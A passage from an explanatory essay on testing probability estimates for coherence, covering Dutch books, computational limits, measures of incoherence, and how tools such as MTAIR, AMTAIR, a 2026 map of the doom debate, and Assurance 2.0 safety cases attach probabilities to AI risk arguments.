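the maximum over b of the minimum over atoms j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ), where Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

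The bracket is the gain on one ticket, which is what it pays in atom j minus its price. The minimum is the bettor's worst result across the atoms, and the maximum is the best worst result that any choice of bets can guarantee. The bettor can always stake nothing, so the maximum is never below zero. The Dutch book against the suitor uses six tickets to guarantee 0.50, which is 0.083 per ticket.

This profit also equals the largest change to any single credence in the gentlest possible correction. The proof has three steps. First, let π be any distribution over the atoms. An average across atoms can't be lower than the worst atom, so the bettor's worst atom can be replaced by the bettor's worst distribution without changing the answer. Second, a standard result, the minimax theorem, allows the order to be reversed, so that someone picks the distribution first and the bettor responds. Third,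 a bettor who knows the distribution does best by staking everything on the credence furthest from it. The profit is then the size of that gap, and the distribution that keeps it smallest gives

arbitrage profit = the minimum over π of the maximum over i of |(Mπ)ᵢ − pᵢ|.

In optimization, this second problem is the dual of the first. For the suitor, the correction lowers each 0.5 to 0.417 and raises each 0 to 0.083. Each number moves by 0.083, which is also the profit per ticket.

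Andrews and Sarkar work out the profit a bettor could make from the stock forecasts described earlier, which assigned probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges and 0.8167 to the two combined. The bettor buys a third of a ticket on each narrow range for a total of 0.2611 and sells a third of a ticket on the combined range for 0.2722. If the return falls in either narrow range, the bettor collects a third and pays out a third. If it falls elsewhere, no ticket pays. The bettor therefore gains 0.0111 whatever happens. The correction changes each probability by 0.0111, raising the narrow ranges to 0.4111 and 0.3944 and lowering the combined range to 0.8056.

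The dual also gives an upper bound on the incoherence that rounding could cause. Rounding a coherent set of credences to four decimal places moves each by at most 0.00005, so the arbitrage profit cannot exceed that amount. Rounding to the nearest five percentage points could by itself produce a profit of up to 0.025, more than twice the profit in the stock example.

### How much computation the test takes

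A set of n statements has up to 2ⁿ atoms, which is 1,024 for ten statements, about a million for twenty and more than a billion for thirty. Carlsmith's six premises generate only 64, so a laptop can test an argument of that size immediately, but large maps are harder to test.

Better software can't entirely remove the difficulty of testing whether a whole set of credences is coherent. Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou (1988), in *Probabilistic Satisfiability*, proved that this problem is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. If a set of m credences is coherent, there is always a solution in which at most m + 1 atoms have a probability above zero, but it is hard to find which atoms those are.

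The proof turns a network-colouring problem into a question about credences. The problem is to give each point one of three colours so that no two connected points match. Each point gets three statements, one for each colour, and each statement has a credence of 1/3. The statements that no point has two colours and that no two connected points share a colour are held with certainty. These credences are coherent exactly when the colouring is possible. A fast general test of coherence would therefore solve every such colouring problem quickly, and three-colouring is NP-complete. Each statement in the construction involves at most two simpler ones, so keeping the individual links simple does not make the test easy.

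In practice, software avoids listing all the atoms by using column generation. Finger describes a version that starts with a few atoms, including some that the links forbid. It finds the distribution over them that matches the credences while putting the least probability on forbidden atoms. A logic solver then searches for a permitted atom that could reduce that probability. If it finds one, the software adds it to the set and solves again. The credences are coherent if the probability on forbidden atoms reaches zero, and incoherent if the solver finds no more useful atoms before then.

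For the doctor's genes, the method starts by giving 60% of patients all three genes and 40% none, which matches the data but breaks the hypothesis. After adding the atoms with exactly two genes, the software can assign each possible pair to 30% of patients, leaving 10% with none. No permitted atom can reduce that 10%, so the software reports a contradiction. Finger notes that the only guaranteed limit on the number of rounds is exponential, though the method often needs to generate only a small fraction of the columns.

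Tree-shaped maps are much easier to check. If we drop the suitor's claim about boxes 1 and 3 and keep his claims about the other two pairs, his credences become coherent, because they all hold if half the time only box 2 is full and half the time only boxes 1 and 3 are. The contradiction arose only when the third pair closed the loop. *Consistency, Acyclicity, and Positive Semirings* (Atserias and Kolaitis, 2020) gives the general result, which Nikolai Vorob'ev first proved for probabilities in 1962. It concerns groups of statements, each with its own probability distribution, where overlapping groups agree about the statements they share. If the groups form no loops, in a precise sense, some distribution over all the statements always fits them. If they do form a loop, some choice of probabilities agrees wherever groups overlap but fits no distribution over all the statements.

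*Kochen-Specker Contextuality* (2021) describes the construction as gluing distributions together where they overlap. For a chain in which A connects to B and B to C, the glued probability of any atom is

P(A, B, C) = P(A, B) × P(B, C) / P(B).

On a tree-shaped map where every statement has a credence, software can therefore test each conclusion with only its own premises. For example, a map might have ten such groups, each with a conclusion and three premises, linked so that the conclusion of one group is a premise of another. The map has 31 statements and more than two billion possible atoms, but ten tests of 16 atoms each are enough. *Easy Cases of Probabilistic Satisfiability* (Andersen and Pretolani, 2001) extends fast methods to some maps that are close to trees. A map stops being a tree when one premise supports two separate conclusions that later meet, or when the estimator adds a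 credence about statements on different branches. Checking each group separately can then miss a contradiction.

### Conditional credences

Most AI risk maps use conditional credences, which fit into the same program after a small change. The condition P(A | B) = c becomes

P(A and B) − c × P(B) = 0,

which is linear in the probabilities of the atoms. In the traveller's original credences, the 0.6 for a storm and the 0.5 for a cancellation if it came give 0.3 to "storm, cancelled" and 0.3 to "storm, sails". Reaching 0.8 for sailing then requires 0.5 for "calm, sails". These already add up to 1.1, so "calm, cancelled" would need a probability of −0.1.

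The software must use the estimator's meaning of "if". Georgakopoulos and colleagues repeat Nilsson's example of someone who gives 0.8 to A and 0.3 to B, and so can't coherently give 0.6 to "A implies B". In logic, "A implies B" means that A is false or B is true, and coherence limits its credence to between 0.3 and 0.5. The conditional credence P(B | A) must be between 0.125 and 0.375. A credence of 0.2 on the line between A and B is therefore coherent only as a conditional credence, and 0.45 only as a credence in the logical statement.

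Conditions with a probability of zero cause a different problem. Suppose the traveller is certain there will be no storm, but gives 0.9 to the ferry being cancelled if there is a storm and 0.9 to it sailing if there is a storm. These two conditional credences should add up to 1. The linear equations don't rule this out, because when P(B) = 0, both sides are zero for any value of c.

Gilio and Sanfilippo (2013), in *Conditional random quantities and compounds of conditionals*, treat a conditional credence as the price of a bet that is called off and refunded if the condition is false. They call credences incoherent if some combination of bets guarantees a profit whenever at least one of the bets goes ahead. Someone who sells the traveller both tickets at 0.9 collects 1.8, then pays out 1 if there is a storm or refunds the 1.8 if there isn't. Each bet can be won, lost or called off, so n conditional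 credences can generate up to 3ⁿ cases.

Their algorithm runs the linear program in rounds. If the first round finds no solution, the credences are incoherent. If it finds one, the algorithm identifies the conditions that have zero probability in every solution. It then retests only the credences that depend on those conditions, assuming that at least one of the conditions is true. It repeats this until a round fails or no such conditions remain. In the second round of the traveller example, a storm is certain, and the two credences of 0.9 contradict each other.

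Coletti, Scozzafava and Vantaggi, in *Default Logic in a Coherent Setting*, describe the result as a series of distributions. The first covers all the atoms, and each later one covers only atoms to which the earlier ones gave zero. Every conditional credence must match the first distribution in the series that gives its condition a positive probability. This requirement matters when a sceptic gives 0 to Carlsmith's first premise and still fills in the other five. An ordinary linear program would accept any further conditional credences the sceptic added below that premise, however badly they conflicted.

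### Ranges instead of single numbers

Estimators who don't want to commit to one number can give a range, and the linear program then uses inequalities instead of equations. In Finger's example, three people observe an ant colony. The first reports that at least 75% of the ants have mandibles or can carry leaves, the second that at most a third have mandibles or cannot carry leaves, and the third that at most 15% have mandibles. All three reports can be true, for example if 70% of the ants can carry leaves but have no mandibles, 5% have mandibles but cannot carry leaves, 5% have both traits, and 20% have neither.

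The statistician Peter Walley, who developed a general theory of such ranges, distinguished two standards. Ranges avoid sure loss if at least one distribution fits inside all of them. His stricter standard, coherence, also requires that each end of each range be reached by some distribution that fits inside the other ranges. Software can check for coherence by finding the smallest and largest probability the ranges allow for each statement and comparing them with the range the estimator gave.

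The two standards can give very different results for the same credences. Suppose the traveller keeps the two storm credences but replaces the 0.8 for sailing with a range of 0.7 to 0.9. The storm credences allow at most 0.7 for sailing, so one distribution fits, with sailing at exactly 0.7, and that is enough to avoid sure loss. The stricter standard rules out every value in the range above 0.7. A checker that applies only the weaker standard would accept the traveller's credences, and any estimator can meet that standard by making the ranges wide enough.

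## Measuring how serious a violation is

Real estimators almost never pass an exact test of coherence. Carlsmith's two totals fail one by about half a percentage point. An election model that gives a candidate 48% on one run and 50% on the next also fails, though Paleka and colleagues don't consider this a reason to dismiss the model. On a yes/no test, that model gets the same result as a forecaster who gives both candidates a 90% chance of winning. Anyone who checks real estimators therefore has to measure the size of a violation and decide what size is acceptable.

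The arbitrage profit from the linear program is one such measure. It is 0.05 for someone who gives 0.5 to a statement and 0.6 to its negation, because lowering both credences by 0.05 makes them coherent. It is also 0.05 for someone who gives 0.89 to a statement and 0.01 to its negation, who would need to raise both by 0.05. Paleka and colleagues criticise measures that treat these two people alike. The first person puts the chance that the statement is false at 50% or 60%, and the second puts it at 11% or 1%, depending on whether they are asked about the statement or its negation.

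### Profit against a market maker

Paleka and colleagues tell the two apart by changing the market in which the bettor trades. The estimator's credences are no longer fixed prices but only the opening prices of a market maker, a trader who raises the price of a ticket as people buy it and lowers the price as they sell. Under the logarithmic rule, a bettor who moves the price of a statement from p₀ to p₁ gains

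log p₁ − log p₀ if the statement is true, and log(1 − p₁) − log(1 − p₀) if it is false,

using natural logarithms. Exploiting a mistake gradually removes it, so the profit stays finite without any limit on the stakes.

Suppose the opening prices are 0.5 for a statement and 0.6 for its negation. The bettor moves them to a coherent pair, p and 1 − p, and chooses p so that the gain is the same whatever happens. If the statement is true, the gain is log(p/0.5) + log(p/0.4), where 0.4 is what the price of the negation leaves for the statement. If it is false, the gain is log((1 − p)/0.5) + log((1 − p)/0.6). The two are equal when p is about 0.449, and the bettor then gains 0.0102 either way. For a credence of a in a statement and b in its negation, the general formula is

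profit = −2 log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

The profit grows roughly with the square of the gap. Credences of 0.5 and 0.51 give a profit of 0.0001, a hundredth of the profit from 0.5 and 0.6, so the measure gives little weight to small violations. It gives more weight to violations near 0 and 1, where credences of 0.89 and 0.01 give a profit of 0.057, more than five times the profit from 0.5 and 0.6.

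Paleka and colleagues found the formulas too convoluted to use for most of their ten kinds of check. Their software instead shifts the prices gradually, keeping the bettor's profit equal in every possible outcome, until the prices are coherent. Profits from different kinds of check are in the same unit, so they can be added.

A check counts as failed if the profit is 0.01 or more. Some cut-off was needed, and this one corresponds to giving the Republican and Democratic candidates a combined 110% chance of winning an election. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, for example, add up to 110% and narrowly fail the check.

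### An allowance for chance

Their second measure, which they call frequentist, compares a violation with the disagreement that chance alone could produce. Imagine a forecaster with a perfect simulator of the world, who runs it n times for each question and reports how often the event happens. This forecaster's answers would contradict each other slightly, because each question gets its own runs. If the true probability is p, the reported one has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. For a statement and its negation the measure is

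|a + b − 1| / √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)),

with a small constant added to prevent division by zero. Paleka and colleagues assume 400 runs and allow 2.58 standard deviations, a limit that the imaginary forecaster would stay within 99% of the time. This gives a threshold of 2.58 × √(1/400), or 0.129. Credences of 0.5 and 0.6 score 0.143 and fail, while 0.5 and 0.59 score 0.128 and pass. Where a link sets only a minimum, as implication does, credences in the right order pass automatically.

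Paleka and colleagues chose the figure of 400 to make the two measures agree on simple examples, not to estimate how noisy any real forecaster is. They leave measuring each forecaster's noise to later work. A model whose answers jump by ten points when it is asked the same question again therefore gets the same allowance for noise as one that always gives the same answer.

### Separating noise from persistent incoherence

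Potash estimates the noise directly. The basic quantity in *Latent Coherence* is a residual, the gap between a directly stated credence and the value computed from its parts, measured in log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)), so

residual = log-odds of the direct credence − log-odds of the computed value.

On this scale, doubling a probability from 1% to 2% is about as big a change as raising it from 33% to 50%. When both probabilities are close to 50%, a residual of 0.1 means they differ by roughly 2.5 percentage points. Potash tests negations separately, by how far the two credences' sum is from 1, but subtracting log-odds works for them too. If a statement has a credence of 0.5 and its negation has 0.6, the negation implies 0.4 for the statement, and the log-odds of 0.5 and 0.4 differ by 0.41.

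A single residual could come from a settled inconsistency or from an answer that happened to be high that time. Potash therefore asks some questions in three wordings, which begin "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". The variance of the residual across the three wordings, averaged over all the questions, gives the noise variance σ². The persistent part is

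persistent residual = √(average over questions of r̄² − σ²/3),

where r̄ is a question's mean residual. The subtraction is needed because some noise survives in an average of only three answers. If the result under the root is negative, the persistent residual counts as zero.

If every question in a test gives residuals of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 across three wordings, the noise is 0.1 and the persistent residual is 0.40, so asking again would not help much. If every question gives 0.5, 0 and −0.5 instead, the noise is 0.5 and the persistent residual is zero. Someone who used only the first wording would see 0.5 in both cases. Two of the seven models that Potash tested had the same average residual, 0.26, but persistent residuals of 0.11 and 0.28.

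The persistent part can be the same on every question or vary between questions. If a model's direct answers are all too high by the same amount, subtracting a constant will fix them, but no single correction will work if they are too high on some questions and too low on others. Potash therefore reports the shared error and the variation between questions separately.

Repeating a question does not remove noise from the score unless the answers are combined before scoring. Andrews and Sarkar usually put each set of questions to their main model five times, calculate the arbitrage profit for each round, and average the five profits. If a forecaster gives 0.55 to both a statement and its negation in one round, and 0.45 to both in the next, the arbitrage profit is 0.05 in each round, and so is the average. Averaging the credences first gives 0.5 for both, which is coherent. Andrews and Sarkar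 average the credences first in a separate experiment.

Potash's method used each wording only once per question, so its noise estimate mixes the effect of rewording with the randomness of asking again. If all three wordings lead to the same misreading, the result will look like persistent incoherence. The method is also harder to use on people, who may remember their first answer and repeat it.

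### A fivefold disagreement about a small risk

Suppose an estimator's probabilities for the premises multiply to a 1% chance of catastrophe, but the estimator gives 0.2% when asked for the chance directly. Routes to catastrophe that the premises leave out cannot explain the gap, because they could only raise the total above 1%. The table compares this case with the earlier one, treating the 1% and the 0.2% as two credences in the same event.

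| Measure | 0.5 for a statement, 0.6 for its negation | 1% and 0.2% for one event | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrage profit (largest adjustment needed) | 0.05 | 0.004 | None set |
| Logarithmic profit | 0.0102 | 0.0031 | 0.01 |
| Frequentist measure | 0.143 | 0.07 | 0.129 |
| Log-odds residual | 0.41 | 1.6 | None set |

The disagreement about catastrophe is the milder violation by the first three measures, and neither threshold flags it. But it is four times as serious as the other violation when measured by the log-odds residual. The choice of measure therefore determines whether anyone notices that an estimator's two figures for the risk of catastrophe differ by a factor of five.

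The logarithmic profit gives extra weight to small probabilities. A gap of 0.8 percentage points near 50% would produce a profit of only 0.00006, about a fiftieth of the profit here. But Paleka and colleagues set the threshold using probabilities near 50%, so it is too lenient for small ones. If the direct estimate stays at 0.2%, the check fails only once the premises multiply to about 2.1%, roughly ten times the direct estimate. Two credences in the same event can never fail the check if both are below 0.99%, even if one is 0.9% and the other is one in a million.

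Such differences can greatly affect decisions, because the expected harm from a catastrophe is proportional to its probability. If a precaution would certainly prevent the catastrophe and would cost 0.5% as much as the catastrophe, it is worth taking when the risk is 1% but not when it is 0.2%.

However, log-odds can exaggerate how serious a violation is. Estimates of one in a million and five in a million also differ by 1.6, though hardly anyone could justify choosing one over the other. Rounding can also create large differences. An estimator who answers in whole percentages and rounds 0.5% up to 1% changes the log-odds by 0.7.

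Potash's procedure would also miss the fivefold disagreement. Probabilities of 0 and 1 have infinite log-odds, so Potash first replaces any answer below 1% with 1% and any answer above 99% with 99%. The 0.2% would become 1%, and the residual would be zero. The cut-off did little harm in the original test. The correct answers to the direct questions were all between 10% and 90%, and the conclusions did not depend on the cut-off. A checker for catastrophe estimates would need a much lower cut-off than 1%.

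### Degrees of incoherence in philosophy

Philosophers want to measure incoherence for a different reason. If nobody can be perfectly coherent, the ideal is useful to real people only if getting closer to it benefits them. In her book *Unsettled Thoughts*, Julia Staffel proposes identifying a benefit of coherent credences, such as safety from guaranteed losses, and then choosing a measure on which people gain more of that benefit as they approach coherence.

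Much of this work builds on *Two Measures of Incoherence* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1998), which divides the bettor's guaranteed profit by the money at risk. Each side's escrow is the most it could lose on the bet. Dividing the profit by the estimator's escrow gives the rate of loss, and dividing it by the bettor's escrow gives the rate of profit.

The rate of loss and the rate of profit can compare the same two people differently. In *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models for Degrees of Incoherence*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1999) consider three options, exactly one of which is true. One person gives them probabilities of 0.5 each and another gives them 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2, so both totals are 1.5. Against the first person, the bettor sells one ticket on each option, collects 1.50 and pays out 1. The bettor could have lost 0.50 on each ticket, so the rate of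 profit is 0.50/1.50, or 1/3. Against the second, the bettor does better by selling tickets on only the first two options. This brings in 1.30 and guarantees a profit of 0.30 with 0.40 + 0.30 at risk, so the rate of profit is 3/7. The rate of loss is 1/3 for both people, and their arbitrage profits are also equal.

*Updating Incoherent Credences* (De Bona and Staffel, 2021) describes six main versions that come from later work by the same three researchers. The limit can apply to the estimator's escrow, the bettor's escrow or the whole stake, and in each case to either the largest bet or the sum of all the bets. Limiting the sum of the stakes gives the arbitrage profit, or largest adjustment. Limiting each stake to 1 gives the total of all the adjustments, known as the Manhattan distance to coherence.

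The last two can reverse a ranking. Suppose Anna and Ben each assign credences to ten unrelated statements and their negations. Anna gives 0.5 and 0.6 to one pair and is coherent on the other nine. Ben gives 0.5 and 0.58 to all ten pairs.

| Measure | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrage profit (largest adjustment) | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Total adjustment | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Checks failed at a logarithmic profit of 0.01 | 1 of 10 | None |
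| Logarithmic profit, added up | 0.010 | 0.065 |

Anna is more incoherent if only the worst mistake counts, and Ben is more incoherent if every mistake counts. De Bona and Staffel prefer the total adjustment because it counts every mistake. They point out that under a limit on the sum of the stakes, giving zero credence to a logical truth fixes a person's score, however good or bad their other credences are. They also prefer stakes to escrows, because escrows don't distinguish small errors about contradictions from large ones. Someone who pays 0.01 for a ticket on a contradiction loses the entire escrow, and so does someone who pays 0.90, so both have a rate of loss of 100%.

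A graded measure can also help to judge how an incoherent person plans to change their credences. De Bona and Staffel imagine Jane and Clara, who both give 0.4 to "A and B", 0.4 to "B without A", 0.9 to B and 0.1 to "not B". The first two credences add up to 0.8 when they should add up to 0.9, the credence in B, so both women have a total adjustment of 0.1. If they learn that B is true, Jane plans to give A a credence of 0.5 and Clara plans to give it 0.3. When these plans are treated as conditional credences, Jane's total adjustment stays at 0.1 but Clara's rises to 0.23. A yes/no test would miss this difference, because both women are incoherent with or without the plans.

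Conditional credences count for less when their condition is unlikely, which affects long chains of premises. Suppose someone accepts Carlsmith's 5.4% for his first five premises together and, conditional on those five, gives 0.9 to the sixth and 0.9 to its negation. The two should add up to 1, so the excess is 0.8. De Bona and Staffel's measure multiplies this excess by the probability of the condition, 0.054, which gives 0.043. If the first five premises came true, the same pair of credences would count for the full 0.8. The philosopher Boris Babic objects on similar grounds to comparing how incoherent people are. Ordinary Bayesian updating can make a person's credences more or less incoherent, depending on what the person learns, so the comparison depends partly on luck.

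Konek, in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, doubts that the size of a guaranteed loss measures what matters in practice. His example is Joshua, who knows that a coin has a 20% chance of landing heads but has a credence of 0.2 in heads and 0.2 in tails. Moving to the nearest coherent credences, 0.5 and 0.5, would remove the guaranteed loss. Suppose Joshua must choose between a bet that pays 3 on heads and 4 on tails and another that loses 1 on heads and pays 6 on tails. Given the coin's real chances, the first is worth 3.8 on average and the second 4.6. If he decides by his credence in heads, he picks the better bet at 0.2 and the worse one at 0.5. Moving to 0.2 and 0.8 would also have made him coherent, and he would still have picked the better bet. Konek therefore proposes measuring the practical value of credences with scoring rules from the same family as the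 Brier score, which score credences by how well they guide decisions across many possible bets.

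## How probabilities are attached to AI risk maps and safety cases

Most tools for mapping AI risk calculate the conclusion's probability from the premises and don't collect a separate estimate of it, so the probabilities users enter are always coherent. A few tools store redundant credences, but contradictions among those credences can easily go unnoticed.

### MTAIR and the Analytica model

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project, or MTAIR, began with Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah's diagram of the main disagreements about advanced AI. According to *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), the team used a literature review and discussions with experts to build a larger map of the hypotheses in the debate and the relationships between them. In *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*, David Manheim (2021) introduced the project as an attempt to turn this map into software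 that could take probabilities. The map alone can show where two people disagree, but it contains only claims and links, without credences that could be checked for incoherence.

The project later produced a model that does take numbers, built in the modelling program Analytica. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes this model, which starts from Carlsmith's six premises and lets users replace his assumptions with their own. Multiplying the six credences gives an "inside view", the estimate that comes from the argument itself. The model combines this with an "outside view", which rests on more general grounds, such as how often abstract arguments about the future turn out to be wrong. Participants in a workshop on the model recommended giving the two views equal weight. An inside view of 5% and an outside view of 1% would then give a combined estimate of 3%.

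The inside and outside views both estimate the risk of catastrophe. The inside view assumes that the argument describes the world correctly, and the outside view can be read as covering the cases where it does not. On that reading, any two figures are coherent, however far apart they are. Someone whose inside view is 40% and whose outside view is 0.1% gets a combined estimate of 20%.

Experts on AI risk can give answers as far apart as 15% and 80% to the same question, so the model also includes a distribution of expert opinion. Its result can depend on how it combines their answers. Suppose half the experts give 80% to each of two premises and the other half give 15% to each. Averaging the answers to each premise and then multiplying gives 23%, while multiplying each expert's answers and then averaging gives 33%. Both results are coherent, so a coherence check could not help to choose between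 them.

Workshop participants also understood the premises differently. Some wanted to split premise 3 in two, separating the chance that developers build misaligned systems from the difficulty of building aligned ones. Premise 4 was hard to estimate because it covers very different situations, including some in which aligned systems are already helping with defence. The threshold of $1 trillion in damage also fitted poorly with a quiet takeover through manipulation and economic pressure. If someone reads a premise one way when assigning it a probability and another way when estimating the total, the two numbers may conflict even though each is reasonable.

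### AMTAIR: from text to network

Building a model like this by hand can take weeks. Meyer (2025), in *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, presents a system called AMTAIR that uses language models to do the job in minutes. The thesis chapter *AMTAIR* describes the process:

1. The software converts a document to a standard format and selects the passages that contain arguments.
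2. A language model lists the claims and works out which ones influence which. It writes the result as an outline in a format called ArgDown, with each cause indented beneath its effect.
3. The software turns the outline into questions. It asks for the probability of each claim, and for the probability of each effect under every combination of its causes.
4. A language model answers the questions. It uses the author's own numbers where there are any and estimates the rest, partly from words such as "likely". The outline with its probabilities is in a format called BayesDown.
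5. The software checks that the arrows form no loops, fills in missing probabilities and builds a Bayesian network that users can explore on screen.

People can correct the outline before the system adds any probabilities.

Meyer's test example is a short text about a lawn. Rain makes the grass wet, and so does the sprinkler, but people don't usually run the sprinkler when it rains. The outline looks like this:

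- The grass is wet
  - It rains
  - The sprinkler is on
    - It rains

Rain appears twice because it influences both the grass and the sprinkler. The text contains no numbers, so the system has to supply them all. It assigns rain a probability of 0.2. The probability that the sprinkler is on is 0.01 if it rains and 0.4 if it does not. The probability that the grass is wet is 0.99 with both rain and the sprinkler, 0.9 with the sprinkler alone, 0.8 with rain alone and 0.01 with neither.

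Those seven numbers determine the whole distribution, so the overall credence that BayesDown also stores for each effect is redundant. The table compares these credences with the values that the other numbers imply, and adds an example from Meyer's network for Carlsmith's argument.

| Claim | Stored credence | Value implied by the other credences |
|---|---|---|
| The sprinkler is on | 0.448 | 0.322 |
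| The grass is wet | 0.322 | 0.453 |
| Existential catastrophe (Carlsmith) | 0.05 | 0.198 |

All three stored credences are incoherent with the other probabilities. The credences for the sprinkler and the wet grass seem to have been swapped. Swapping them back corrects the one for the sprinkler but leaves the one for the grass slightly off, because 0.448 omits the chance that the grass is wet without rain or the sprinkler. Meyer argues that this example is coherent because every distribution adds up to 1 and no conditional probabilities are missing. Both observations are correct, but these checks cannot detect swapped credences.

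In the Carlsmith example, the network assigns a probability of 0.208 to humanity's disempowerment and 0.95 to a catastrophe if that happens, which multiply to 0.198. But 0.208 is the product of the probabilities of only Carlsmith's first three premises. Disempowerment requires the first five, whose product is 0.054, and multiplying that by 0.95 gives 0.051, which matches the stored 5%. A checker that relied on the network would report that Carlsmith's estimates were inconsistent by a factor of four, when the mistake arose in the extraction. Another chapter, *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, lists different credences for Carlsmith, 80%, 95%, 40%, 65%, 50% and 65%, citing the MTAIR version of his argument. These multiply to 6.4%, though the chapter gives the total as about 5%.

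The full Carlsmith network has 23 claims and 29 arrows, and the software generated more than 100 questions about it. Carlsmith gives only six credences in his main argument, so the language model must have supplied most of the answers. Any contradictions among those answers would reveal more about the model's estimates than about Carlsmith's.

### How extraction errors affect a check

In the appendix *The Validation Frontier*, Meyer reports that AMTAIR's F1 score for structure was between 0.75 and 0.80 on well-organised texts. A perfect F1 score is 1, and both missed items and wrongly added ones lower it. AMTAIR performed about 20% worse on informal blog posts. The probabilities it extracted were within 0.15 of expert estimates in 70% of cases. It is hard to judge how reliable these figures are, because the appendix does not give the number of documents they cover and the AMTAIR chapter describes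 comprehensive validation as future work. The figures also come from language models available by early 2025, and newer models may do better.

Errors of this size can cause a coherent author to fail a consistency check. If an author gives 0.5 to a statement and 0.5 to its negation, but the software records the second number as 0.6, the pair fails at the threshold that Paleka and colleagues use.

People also produce different maps and probabilities from the same paper. Johannes Meyer and Jelena Meyer independently mapped a paper by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen about existential risks from current and near-term AI. Their maps agreed on about 85% of the main causal relationships and 70% of the claims, but the correlation between their probabilities was only about 0.6. According to the appendix *Bucknall Case Study*, their estimates differed by 20 to 30 percentage points in places. Bucknall and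 Dori-Hacohen's paper gives few explicit probabilities, so the two mappers had to put numbers on phrases such as "may intensify". Each took four to six hours, while AMTAIR processed the same paper in under two minutes.

Links tend to be harder to extract than the claims they connect. Scharfenberger and Funk used language models to extract hypotheses from empirical studies. At best, the models recovered 79.2% of the concepts, but only 58.4% of the linked sets of concepts and 39.3% of the full hypotheses.

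In the appendix *Prompt Engineering*, Meyer describes typical mistakes of early versions of the system, such as inventing claims to complete an argument, naming claims inconsistently and confusing logical support with causation. Meyer adds in the chapter *Discussion* that the system may miss a connection between two claims, or have trouble telling whether one supports the other or is merely related to it.

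Some misreadings create false violations. Suppose an author gives 0.7 to a claim and 0.5 to a conclusion that the claim supports but does not guarantee. If the software records the link as a guarantee, the conclusion must have a probability of at least 0.7, so the author's 0.5 looks like a mistake. Leaving out a route to the conclusion has a similar effect. Meyer's network of Carlsmith's argument gives catastrophe a probability of zero if humanity is not disempowered. This rules out routes to catastrophe that skip a premise, so an overall estimate of 7% would look like a mistake even though Carlsmith's six credences allow it.

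Other misreadings make the software miss real violations. The two people who mapped the Bucknall paper were unsure whether AI-assisted monitoring of citizens is a cause of a stable repressive regime or part of what defines one. Suppose an author gives such a regime a probability of 0.3 and the monitoring 0.2. If the monitoring is part of the definition, these credences are incoherent, because the regime cannot exist without it. If the software records the monitoring as only one possible cause, they pass the check. Or suppose an author gives a claim 10% on one page and 30% on another, under a different name. If the software treats the two names as different claims, it will miss the inconsistency.

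Meyer found that language models often broke the rules of probability when they extracted credences one at a time, so he wrote a separate prompt that stresses consistency. A model following that prompt might remove contradictions that were in the text by adjusting an author's conflicting numbers until they agree. Meyer thinks the system should flag contradictions instead, but he lists automated consistency checking as future work.

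### The 2026 map of the doom debate

Sean Herrington's *We made a map of the doom debate* describes an online map that avoids extraction errors by having readers enter their own probabilities. Herrington led the team that built it at the 2026 AI Safety Camp, a research programme. Readers choose a danger, such as an existential catastrophe, and a period, such as the next 30 years. The map then divides the possibilities into branches. At each division, it averages the probability of the danger in the two branches, weighted by how likely each branch is.

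The basic map has four divisions. AI either makes the danger worse or does not. If it does, most of the danger comes from a single AI or from several. A single AI either has an internal model of the danger it is causing or does not. If it has one, it either expects the danger to occur or does not. The reader needs a probability for each of the four divisions and one for the danger at the end of each of the five branches. Any nine numbers between 0 and 1 are coherent.

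Readers can also override part of the map by entering a number higher up. This number is redundant if they have filled in the branches below it. For example, a reader might put the danger at 10% in worlds where AI makes things worse, but on the branches below give a 60% chance to a single AI, with a 30% danger, and a 40% chance to several AIs, with a 10% danger. The lower branches imply 22%. The site uses the 10% unless the reader clicks a symbol to switch to the 22%. Herrington doesn't mention any warning that the two numbers conflict, though the site already has all the information needed to give one.

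The site's comparison tools instead show where people disagree. In one example, person A puts the danger from several AIs at 10% and person B puts it at 15%. Adopting B's figure would raise A's overall estimate by 2.2 percentage points, which implies that A gives the branch with several AIs a probability of 44% (2.2 divided by 5). The site also offers ready-made worldviews for prominent people, but an AI estimated the numbers from public statements, and the people have not endorsed the estimates.

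While dividing up the possibilities for the map, the team noticed that they had been assuming any dangerous AI would want to cause harm. They came to think it much more likely that a powerful and otherwise aligned AI could cause a catastrophe by mistake. Their views changed because they listed the possibilities, not because they found a contradiction. Some readers objected that the last two divisions had little to do with the risk, and that the map left out questions they cared about more, such as how fast AI will advance and whether governments will agree to a ban.

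### Probabilities in safety cases

A safety case, also called an assurance case, resembles an argument map. The top claim is that a system is safe enough to use, and the evidence is at the bottom. In Bloomfield and Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, assessors estimate their confidence in each claim only after they have checked that the argument is logically sound and looked for objections to it.

*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) explains how to carry these probabilities up the argument. Suppose engineers test a program and their tests reach a certain level of coverage. This suggests that the program has no unreachable code, which might cause trouble if a fault activated it. An assessor might have 80% confidence in the coverage claim and 95% confidence in the inference from coverage to the absence of unreachable code. The inference may also depend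 on a side condition, such as the engineers having measured the code that will actually run. If the assessor has 90% confidence in that condition, the confidence that the program has no unreachable code is 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.9, or 68.4%.

Confidence is harder to calculate when a step has several subclaims. Bloomfield and Rushby previously offered two methods for this: a product method, which multiplies the confidences, and a "sum of doubts" method, which is Adams's bound. With the second method, confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8 leave doubts of 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2, which add up to 0.45, so the claim they support gets a confidence of at least 0.55. In December 2025 Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending either method for general use. Both produce very low confidence at the top of a large argument and take almost no account of why each step has several subclaims.

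Their new method accounts for how much of the doubt about the main claim each subclaim removes, and whether different subclaims remove the same doubts. The table shows the results of the old and new calculations for the same three confidences.

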